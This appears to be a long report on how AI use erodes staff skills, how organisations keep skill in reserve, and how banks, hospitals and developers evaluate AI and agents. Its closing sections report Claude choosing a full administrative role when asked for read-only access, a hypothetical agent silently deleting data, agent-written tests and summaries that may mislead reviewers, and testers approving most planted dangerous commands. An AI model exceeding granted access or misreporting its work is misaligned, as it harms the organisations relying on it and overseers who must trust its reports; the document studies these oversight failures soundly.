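Yuichi Mori, the senior author of the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial with a different design. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth that may be an adenoma) of at least 5 mm across 5,013 colonoscopies.

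| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did better with AI, then returned to about their starting level once they no longer had it. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Individually, six of the 13 did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

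These results are reassuring, but they don't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the data are also consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. That group was also still learning during the roughly 17 months between its first and last phases, so ordinary progress may have hidden some loss.

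Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing from the AI, may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained them, and the others showed no clear change. General improvement over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill here too.

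A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. The letter suggests the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The researchers matched patients instead of assigning them at random, so the patients without AI may have been sicker. But the letter is still a useful warning for any organisation that tracks skill with a single count, because the count can stay high while staff miss more of the most important errors.

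Together, the three studies are consistent with a small or temporary fall in unaided detection, and perhaps none at all. They can't show what happens to people who use AI for every case over many years. The nearest example is a group of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, Tapani Rinta-Kahila of the Hanken School of Economics told Scientific American.

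### Learning to program with an AI assistant

New staff have no old skill to fall back on, so it matters whether they learn enough while AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

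In a study done at Anthropic, an AI company, programmers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked without it, according to the company. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill a person most needs to check what AI has written. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. Using AI did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

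Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What the programmer did | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
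| Started with questions, then let AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people in the first and fourth rows worked in almost the same way until the code was finished, because AI wrote it for both groups, but the two people in the first row then asked how it worked. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked questions may already have been keener or quicker learners, so an employer who requires everyone to ask follow-up questions may see a smaller benefit.

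### Giving up sooner

AI can also affect how hard people try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 participants, of whom 1,058 were included in the analysis. Some could use an AI assistant that supplied correct answers on request. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on the last three problems alone. They could skip a problem without penalty.

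| Last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the harm because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test they took before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could be due to chance.

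In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mostly used it to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked AI for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but the people with AI had again chosen how to use it.

The effect appeared within about 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether it lasts until the next day. Participants also earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, so some may have skipped problems out of annoyance at losing the assistant. Staff whose work has consequences might try harder.

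In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) let participants pay a small price to reveal the position of one object. Among the 124 people analysed, those who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. How often they asked made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for this time. Participants' results with AI also gave too high an estimate of how well they would do without it, so a manager who judges trainees by their AI-assisted work is likely to overestimate what they can do alone.

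A sensible rule is for trainees to attempt a task before asking the AI, and to correct their own errors where they can. The evidence for this rule is mostly correlational, but following it has few drawbacks.

### Why a better checker can leave staff weaker

An organisation could understand all of this and still let skills decline. Gan and Gan show why with a model in which staff and an automated checker look for the same kind of error, and the checker sometimes stops working. Staff lose part of their skill in each period, and the organisation can restore it by paying for practice and training. It spends the amount that minimises the combined cost of practice, training and the errors that get through.

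The result depends on how much extra skill is worth. Extra skill adds less as the checker improves, so the organisation has less reason to pay for it. For staff who catch 50% of errors on their own, one more unit of skill (one point of the squared sensitivity index) would, by the model's formula, raise detection by about 11 percentage points with no checker, about 2 with a fairly good checker, and 0.1 with an excellent one, which already catches nearly everything.

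Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each has just been through a long spell in which the checker worked, and then it fails:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
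| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation, not from measurements in any workplace. The simulation assumes, for instance, that staff lose 15% of their skill per period and that the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. The organisation with the best checker keeps some training but no routine practice. When the checker fails, the organisation's staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people with no specialist skill would catch. They recover most of the loss within ten periods because retraining starts at once.

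Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But its misses are concentrated in the periods when the checker is down, when it misses 41.3% of errors on average, compared with 23.0% for the other organisation. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm an undetected error can do. Someone who runs a payroll system might accept it, but someone who runs an intensive care unit probably would not.

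All three organisations in the table bear all the harm from their errors, but many real organisations bear only part of it. If the organisation with the middle checker bore only 30% of the harm, it would keep so little skill that its staff would catch 23% of errors when the checker failed, instead of 50%. The housing office is in this position because a family it wrongly refuses bears most of the harm.

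The model leaves out the possibility that skilled people benefit more from a good tool. A radiologist may know which of a tool's marks deserve a second look, and in that case a better tool could make skill more valuable. Nobody has tested whether real organisations cut practice as the model predicts. Gan and Gan propose giving a checker to teams in random order and repeatedly testing them without it.

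### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation may require staff to catch a certain share of errors even when the checker is down. Planning to retrain them once it fails won't meet this requirement, because training takes time to help and their skills keep fading in the meantime.

Let K be the level of skill the organisation requires and S the level its staff have when the checker fails. A share q of their skill survives each period, so they have qS left after one period, q²S after two, and so on. If new training first helps L periods after the failure, staff must cope without it at the moment of failure and for the next L − 1 periods. Their skill is lowest at the end of that stretch, when it has shrunk to q^(L−1) × S. This must still be at least K, which gives Gan and Gan's reserve rule:

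S ≥ K / q^(L−1)

With q = 0.9 and L = 4, the divisor is 0.9³, or 0.729, so staff need 1.372 times the required skill at the start. Suppose the requirement is to catch 50% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of correct outputs. In Gan and Gan's detection model, this is what happens with and without the reserve:

| Periods since the checker failed | Errors caught, starting at the requirement | Errors caught, starting with the reserve |
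|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 47% | 57% |
| 2 | 44% | 53% |
| 3 | 41% | 50% |

An organisation that needs staff to catch half of all errors throughout the failure should therefore make sure they catch about 60% beforehand. The reserve needed grows quickly if training is slow. With L = 8, staff would need 2.09 times the required skill.

The rule assumes that nothing restores skill until the new training takes effect. The organisation needs a smaller reserve if staff relearn by checking cases by hand during the failure, if trainees who started earlier are about to qualify, or if the checker will be back sooner.

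An organisation can estimate L from how long past trainees took to become competent. Estimating q is much harder because it requires repeated tests without AI over a long time, and none of the colonoscopy studies provides a value. Until an organisation has its own data, it can try several plausible values of q and see how much the answer changes.

### Rules for reactor operators and airline pilots

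Nuclear power and aviation don't wait for such estimates. Their American regulators set minimum amounts of practice, which Gan and Gan describe:

| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the past 90 days |
| If they fall short | 40 hours of supervised shift work before they return to duty | They may not fly passengers until they meet the minimum |
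| Rare events | Yearly practice of specified abnormal events, in a simulator if necessary | Covered by separate training rules |

Reactor operators must also pass an operating test every year. The test matters because 56 hours at the controls of a normally running plant may teach them little about emergencies, as Bainbridge warned.

The takeoff and landing rule has a similar weakness. Margondai and colleagues describe research on airline pilots by Casner and others, who found that automation leaves manual control largely intact but weakens pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A count of landings mostly covers manual control, the skill that fades least. Recent practice still helps with manual flying. Among 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, it predicted the quality of a hand-flown precision approach better than total flying experience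 did.

Organisations also need to record minimum practice to know whether it happens. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because manual handling errors had increased. Three years later, an audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency had no procedure for checking that pilots who monitor automation also stay proficient at manual flying, and was not well placed to determine how often they flew by hand.

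Gan and Gan suggest that organisations with AI checkers copy three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum number of cases checked without AI, a regular test without AI, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors staff need to catch, not on hours. A reviewer who still passes the test after little practice doesn't need more. If someone fails despite plenty of practice, they need a different kind of practice.

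### AI-free sessions, rotation and simulation

None of the usual ways to maintain skill has strong evidence behind it in AI-assisted work. Mori told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

The simplest approach is to switch the AI off for part of the week. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, and their detection rate on the days without it still fell. The Japanese doctors also worked in rooms with and without AI, apparently with no decline. AI-free time alone therefore doesn't guarantee that staff keep their skills. It is more likely to help if staff find out afterwards what they missed and treat the session as real work instead of an interruption.

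Deciding applications by hand also leaves less time for checking AI-written letters, so the housing office gives up some accuracy now to keep its reviewers able to judge applications later. Suppose each of its eight reviewers spends two hours a week deciding applications by hand, at 30 minutes each. Together they complete 32 applications. In those 16 hours they could have checked 160 letters and caught about six serious mistakes, or somewhat fewer if the letters left unchecked are the least risky ones.

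A less demanding version is for reviewers to decide some cases themselves before they open the AI's draft. They get practice while still producing the letter each applicant needs, and the office learns how often they disagree with the AI. Similarly, the radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial read each scan before they turned on the AI's marks.

Rotation moves people between checking AI output and doing the underlying work for weeks or months at a time. This gives them longer practice and a wider range of cases than a two-hour session. It is practical only where staff still do enough of the work without AI, which rules it out for fully automated tasks. People who return to checking may also need time to learn how the tool has changed.

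Simulation suits situations that are too rare or dangerous to practise on the job, such as a reactor fault or a tool that fails in the middle of a busy shift. A review of medical education that Gan and Gan cite found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But somebody has to invent each exercise, and invented cases may not have the variety of routine work. Simulation is therefore better for preparing staff for known emergencies than for maintaining their general judgement.

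### Junior posts kept for learning

Many professions train people by giving them the simple cases first. A junior at a housing office might have spent a year writing routine approval letters before handling disputed refusals. If AI now writes the approvals, the junior's post looks unnecessary, and an office that cuts it will notice no difference for a while.

Suppose the office needs at least six fully trained reviewers, has eight, and loses one a year. With no new recruits, it will have six after two years and five after three. If a junior takes two years to train, the replacement has to start training within the first year, when the office still appears to have more reviewers than it needs. In the reserve rule, L is now two years, and resignations lower q just as forgetting does.

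An employer can try to hire experienced people instead of training juniors, which may be cheaper for a single office. This can't work for a whole profession, because every experienced reviewer started as a junior. Employers that train people also risk losing them to employers that don't, which is a reason for professional bodies or groups of employers to share the cost of training.

Keeping the junior post is not enough to build skills if the junior only approves AI drafts. The experiments with programmers suggest that juniors should complete a share of ordinary cases themselves, with a senior colleague or the AI commenting afterwards. The work will then be slower and the post more expensive than the output alone would justify, so the organisation should budget part of the cost as training.

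Juniors can still benefit from using AI. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving colonoscopy software mainly to trainees and doctors early in their careers, because they were the ones it helped. This advice conflicts with the programming results less than it seems to, because a doctor still has to steer the camera and inspect the bowel while the software marks suspicious spots, whereas a programmer can let an assistant do the entire task. When a tool takes over more of the task, the employer has to plan more separate practice for juniors.

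### When the skill is not worth keeping

People have given up many skills to machines without much harm. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They argue that generative AI might be different because a calculator takes over only the arithmetic, while a language model can take over the reasoning too. This is still a hypothesis with limited evidence.

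Organisations don't need to keep a large reserve of skill for emergencies if something else gives enough protection in time. A second checker can do this if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first or make the same mistakes. For example, two AI tools that consult the same outdated policy manual will approve the same wrong letters.

Pausing the work until the tool is back is often cheaper still, where the delay is safe. If the housing office's tool is down for a day, most letters can wait, and staff can handle the urgent ones by hand. A hospital can't postpone reading the scan of a patient who may be bleeding into the brain, so its radiologists must be able to read it unaided. The length of a failure matters as much as how often failures happen. Losing the tool on 20 separate days may cause the office little trouble, but losing it for 20 days in a row would leave thousands of families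 waiting.

Outside experts are a third option if they can arrive before the next important decision. The organisation should check that they will be available, because when a widely used tool has a fault, all its customers will turn to the same few people.

Where none of these is available, the cost of the reserve depends on how good the checker is. In Gan and Gan's simulation, requiring organisations to catch at least half of all errors during any failure raised costs by about 15% for the one with the best checker. It added no costs for the two with weaker checkers, which already kept enough skill.

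These alternatives replace only the skills that staff need once a system is known to have failed. Someone still has to notice that a tool has started to make mistakes before anyone can pause it, and staff who review its output every day need to recognise a wrong answer. An office that relies on a pause can let its staff forget how to process 600 applications a day by hand, but they still need to be able to tell whether an application was decided correctly.

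## Who does the evaluating inside and outside the organisation

Even staff who can judge whether a decision is right see only the cases that reach them. Organisations therefore divide evaluation among several groups, and sometimes pay outsiders to do part of it.

### One fault, three layers

The template by Gaube and colleagues has three layers: real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of many cases, and compliance oversight of rules and contracts. The same fault can look different at each layer.

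Suppose a hospital's bleed detector catches 86% of bleeds, as Medica's did. After an update, it catches only 60% in patients who have had brain surgery. Over three months, the hospital sees 300 patients with bleeds:

| | Bleeds | Missed by the tool at its usual rate | Missed by the tool after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with earlier brain surgery | 40 | 6 | 16 |
| All other patients | 260 | 36 | 36 |
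| Total | 300 | 42 | 52 |

If ten radiologists share the work, each will see about one extra miss in three months, which nobody would notice. The total is not much more informative, because chance would raise it from 42 to 52 or higher in about 6% of quarters. But chance would almost never raise the number of misses among the surgery patients from 6 to 16.

A safety officer can see that difference only if the hospital's records connect the tool's output, the radiologist's final report and the patient's surgical history. An officer who compares 20 patient groups every quarter will find some that look bad by chance, so they need to check a suspicious result on more scans. Bleeds that both the tool and the radiologist missed won't appear in these figures. The hospital learns of them when a patient gets worse and somebody files a complaint or an incident report, which may go to a different office.

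| | What they can see of this fault | What they must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (real-time) | Single bleeds that the tool missed | Each correction |
| Safety officers (systemic) | Too many misses among surgery patients | A warning to radiologists, and the figures to managers and the provider |
| Compliance staff | Complaints, and any breach of a duty or contract | Bleeds that nobody caught at the time, and any new limit on the tool's use |

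Compliance staff also have to judge whether a tool's results are fair, which they can't do from the figures alone. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that transcribes recorded interviews and scores the applicants. Its transcripts are worse when the sound is poor and the applicant's first language isn't English, which can lower the score. A hiring manager can spot a bad transcript and ignore that applicant's score, and a technician can see that scores have shifted for a whole group. A compliance officer then has to decide whether the shift is unfair.

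### Effective challenge in banks

American banks set up separate teams to check their statistical models long before generative AI. They use these models to estimate, for example, which borrowers will repay and how much a portfolio could lose. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, became the standard account of how to do this. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

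Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need the right incentives, competence and influence. A validator falls short if, for example, their bonus depends on launching the model, they can't follow the mathematics, or nobody reads their reports.

The regulators welcomed questions from the people who use a model but warned that these tend to be one-sided. A trading desk, for example, is more likely to complain about a model that overstates the risk of its positions than about one that understates it.

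A validation team therefore consists mainly of people who neither built the model nor use it. They first examine the design, including whether the data represent the bank's own customers and whether small changes in the inputs cause large changes in the result. Once the model is in use, they check that its data and code are still sound and compare its estimates with those of other models. They also compare its forecasts with what happened, which is called back-testing.

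Banks estimate a daily "value at risk", a loss they should exceed on only a small share of days. If that share is 1%, losses should exceed the figure on two or three of 250 trading days. If they exceed it on ten, the model almost certainly underestimates the risk. Validators also check whether the bad days come close together, since a model can have the right number of bad days over a year and still fail in a crisis.

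Under the 2011 guidance, banks should record why staff override a model and track how those decisions turn out. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. Tracking outcomes avoids much of the ambiguity of relying on the override rate alone.

Validators also need authority over how a model is used. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight limits, until those deficiencies are resolved. The bank should keep a list of all its models and review each one at least once a year. Internal auditors check that the validators are doing their job, without repeating the validation.

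### How a faulty model passed review at JPMorgan

JPMorgan Chase had a model review group when it lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. The bank's own investigation, the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), describes how a new value-at-risk model passed review that January. The investment office that made the trades had been exceeding its risk limit, and the new model roughly halved its reported risk.

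The developer had never built such a model. The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data into them by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, the change of 2 is 40% of the average but only 20% of the sum, so the mistake halved the measured change.

The review group knew about some of the operational weaknesses and approved the model anyway. The task force found some evidence that the group had hurried because of pressure from the investment office, which wanted a lower risk figure. The model made the losing trades look safer than they were, though it did not cause them. Although the reviewers were a separate team on the organisation chart, they either lacked the influence to make the office wait or didn't use it.

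### What replaced the 2011 guidance

In April 2026, American regulators replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Effective challenge is still in it, and now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. But several other things are different:

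| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Main audience | Banks generally, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Simple arithmetic and fixed rules | Not expressly excluded | Excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

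The new guidance also ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review, not the structure of the organisation. JPMorgan's experience supports this, although a bank could use the guidance as an excuse to put validators closer to the people whose work they check. Excluding simple rules is risky. Robodebt's income averaging was simple arithmetic, and it did more harm than many complicated models.

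The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that supervisors will not criticise banks just for departing from the guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Bank supervision soon extended to generative AI. In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of generative AI and agents. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it includes human approval of consequential decisions and testing whether controls work, but creates no new requirements for banks. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, also have a guide. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September.

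A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications can therefore expect questions about the model, but no longer has a detailed federal standard for validating it. The 2011 method is still a sensible starting point, but back-testing will be harder because a written assessment doesn't give a single number to compare with the outcome.

### Designing for overseers who fail

Validation teams check models, but the people who oversee those models also need checking. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. The idea comes from democratic theory. Democracies have elections, courts and limited terms of office because officials may abuse their power, and the sociologist Piotr Sztompka argues that these safeguards can increase people's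 trust in a government.

Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it takes effect, such as a doctor using a diagnostic tool, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor or an appeals body. Laux's six principles are mainly for public institutions:

| Principle | What it means for oversight | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Show evidence that the overseers can do the job | People may disagree about what a fair result is |
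| Periodical mandates | Replace auditors at intervals, so that they don't depend on one client | New auditors know less about the system |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide | Groups can amplify mistakes |
| Limited competence of institutions | Limit each body's powers and let others check it | Power may pass to a less capable body |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let affected people appeal or go to court | They need to know how oversight failed |
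| Transparency | Publish how oversight works and how well it performs | The public must be able to understand it |

Laux expects all six principles to improve incentives but is less sure that they make overseers more competent. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test any of them.

### Whether two reviewers are better than one

Collective decision-making is the easiest of Laux's principles to test. The EU's AI Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd. Laux argues that a second person may guard against bad motives, but that two people are almost always too few to improve a group's accuracy, so a rule with that aim should require three.

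The arithmetic only partly supports this. Take the earlier reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, and add colleagues who are equally good and make their mistakes independently. Among 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong:

| Rule for flagging an output | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 49 |
| Two reviewers, either can flag it | 15 | 96 |
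| Two reviewers, both must flag it | 5 | 2 |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 10 | 7 |

Three reviewers catch as many errors as one and raise far fewer false alarms. Two reviewers can also help if the organisation bases its rule for stopping an output on the relative harm of missed errors and delays. Where a missed error is much worse than a delay, either reviewer should be able to stop an output. Requiring both to agree halves the number of errors caught compared with using one reviewer.

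In practice reviewers are seldom independent. For example, a reviewer who would catch 50% of errors working alone might relax and catch only 40% because a colleague will check the output later. The colleague, seeing that someone has already approved it, might catch only 20% of the remaining errors. Together they would catch 52%, so the organisation would pay for two reviews and catch barely more errors than with one.

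A second reviewer may not catch the errors that the first one misses. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews in a simulated flight task were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation did not report, and to follow its wrong instructions. Crew members talk to each other, so reviewers who work separately might do better. But they may still make the same mistake if they have both read the same persuasive explanation from the AI.

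An organisation can reduce the problem by hiding each reviewer's decision from the other, and by having at least one of them judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. It can then plant errors to measure how many the pair catches compared with one person.

Double review also takes time from other cases. The housing office has 30 hours a day for review, enough to check the riskier 300 of its 600 letters once and catch about 19 mistakes. If the mistakes are spread evenly among those 300 letters, checking 150 of them twice would catch fewer than 12 mistakes, even with fully independent reviewers. The office should therefore keep double review for the few letters that could do the most harm, such as those that would end a family's tenancy.

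### Central teams and departments

Large organisations also have to decide whether their evaluators work in a central team or in individual departments. A central team can employ a statistician even when no single department has enough work for one. It can notice that three departments' tools depend on the same faulty data, and it has less reason to defend a tool that a department head chose. But it may not know that a certain kind of scan is hard to read or that a benefit rule has an exception. Staff in the department know these things, and they will notice sooner when the work changes.

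In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC offered a sensible compromise that let developers and users do some of the validation themselves, provided that an independent party reviewed their work critically and did further checks. In a hospital, for example, radiologists could choose difficult scans and agree on the right answers, while a central team designed the test, analysed the results and had the power to suspend the tool. If the radiologists also chose which results to report, the central team would add little independence.

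Someone has to be responsible for the decision in either arrangement. A department may assume that the central team has tested a tool, while the central team assumes that the department would have asked for a test. A single list of tools, with the date of each one's last test and the name of the person responsible, makes such gaps easy to see.

### Unequal capacity in American hospitals

Many hospitals have no central team to argue about. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a national survey from 2023:

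| | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Used predictive models | 65% of all hospitals |
| Used models from their patient-record supplier | 79% of those with models |
| Tested models for accuracy on their own data | 61% of those with models |
| Tested models for bias on their own data | 44% of those with models |

About a quarter of all hospitals were using predictive models without having tested their accuracy locally. More than half of the hospitals with models had not tested them for bias, so they could easily have missed that a tool worked badly for one group of patients. The hospitals reported their own practices, and those that said they had tested a model might have done a careful study or only looked quickly at a few results.

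Hospitals were more likely to test models if they had high profit margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed models themselves. A hospital that can build a model already employs people who know how to test one. A small hospital that buys its model from its records supplier may have nobody with that knowledge, even though its model is more likely to have been developed somewhere with different patients.

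### Buying evaluation from outside

A small hospital could pay an outside firm or a university to test its AI tools, and several hospitals could share the cost. An outside evaluator may bring skills the hospital lacks and has no career there to protect. However, hospitals that can't test a tool themselves may have trouble telling a good evaluator from a bad one.

Laux warns that outside auditors may go easy on clients to win repeat business. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar objection to letting AI developers pick their safety auditors, and proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk. A deployer has less reason to want a flattering report on somebody else's product, unless it has already signed a five-year contract or mainly wants a certificate to show a regulator. It should therefore commission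 the test before it buys the tool, and pay the same fee whatever the result.

The buyer also has to understand what the results mean. Suppose a firm offers to check all 600 of the housing office's daily letters and advertises that its verdicts are 95% accurate. Since 95% of the letters are correct anyway, a firm that approved every letter unread could advertise the same figure. Someone at the office has to know to ask for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and to ask which letters the firm tested itself on and who decided the right answers.

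The office can measure the hit rate by planting known errors in the letters it sends to the firm. It can also recheck a random sample of the letters the firm has approved. If it finds no mistakes in n letters, the upper limit on the share of letters with mistakes is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After fifty clean letters, the rate could still be as high as 6%, which is no better than having no outside check. Three hundred clean letters lower the limit to 1%, but checking them at six minutes each takes all 30 hours of a day's review time. The real limit is slightly higher because the office's own reviewers also miss some mistakes.

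This works only while the office still has people who can recognise a wrong letter. Outsourcing can deprive them of practice, as an automated checker does in Gan and Gan's model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to name a staff member who could understand and evaluate outside validators' work, make sure the bank fixed the problems they found, and plan for when the validators were no longer available. In its 2026 version, the Federal Reserve asks only for "proper oversight" of outside help and clear roles. The older advice is more useful to a small organisation because it describes a job the organisation can give to a particular person.

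## Evaluating agents and work that staff cannot fully check

A reviewer at the housing office who has the applicant's file can tell within minutes whether a letter is right. It is much harder to check the work of agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out many steps with little human input. An agent can do a day's work before anyone looks at it.

Suppose the office asks an agent to move its tenancy records to a new database. The agent reads the old tables, writes code to convert them, runs it, fixes errors, deletes temporary files and reports that it has finished. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that the agent doesn't correct, a job of 50 steps has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a job of 200 steps has an 87% chance. The result may still look fine. If the agent deleted a table of old rent arrears, only someone who reads the log or needs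 that table will notice.

A database can be designed in many acceptable ways, so a reviewer has no single correct answer to compare a design with. Some faults are also visible only to a specialist. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how an employee asked Claude, the company's AI model, to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check stopped it. Someone who didn't know what each role allowed could easily have approved the request.

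### Developers' shortcuts

Software developers were among the first to supervise agents as part of their daily work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers put in much of their effort before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. They seldom watched the agent work, probably because it finished each small piece quickly.

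Most of the checking came afterwards, and developers found it hard because they had not written the code. One of them spent quite a while working out how to make a change as small as a font size. When an agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again, since it might have changed other parts too. They coped by taking shortcuts:

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent may not follow the plan |
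| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | The tests may not cover the fault, especially if the same agent wrote them |
| Skim the code and the agent's summary | Small errors are easy to miss, and the summary may be wrong |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar technology | The developer may not recognise an error |

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

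Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair, since nobody can read everything an agent produces, but interviews can't show how many errors get through. Relying on tests is the easiest shortcut to defend, if people take responsibility for the tests. One developer suggested that people could then stop reading the code altogether, which would work only if the tests covered everything that matters. For example, tests that check rent totals won't reveal that the new database shows tenants' addresses to anyone who logs in.

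The developers were heavy users at well-resourced companies, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks. The longer jobs that agents now do are likely to be harder to supervise.

### Approving an agent's requests

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem to think harder about a plan than about one command in a long series.

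To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could actually run. The company then gave the same commands to its automated check, a classifier that judges each action before the agent takes it:

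| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

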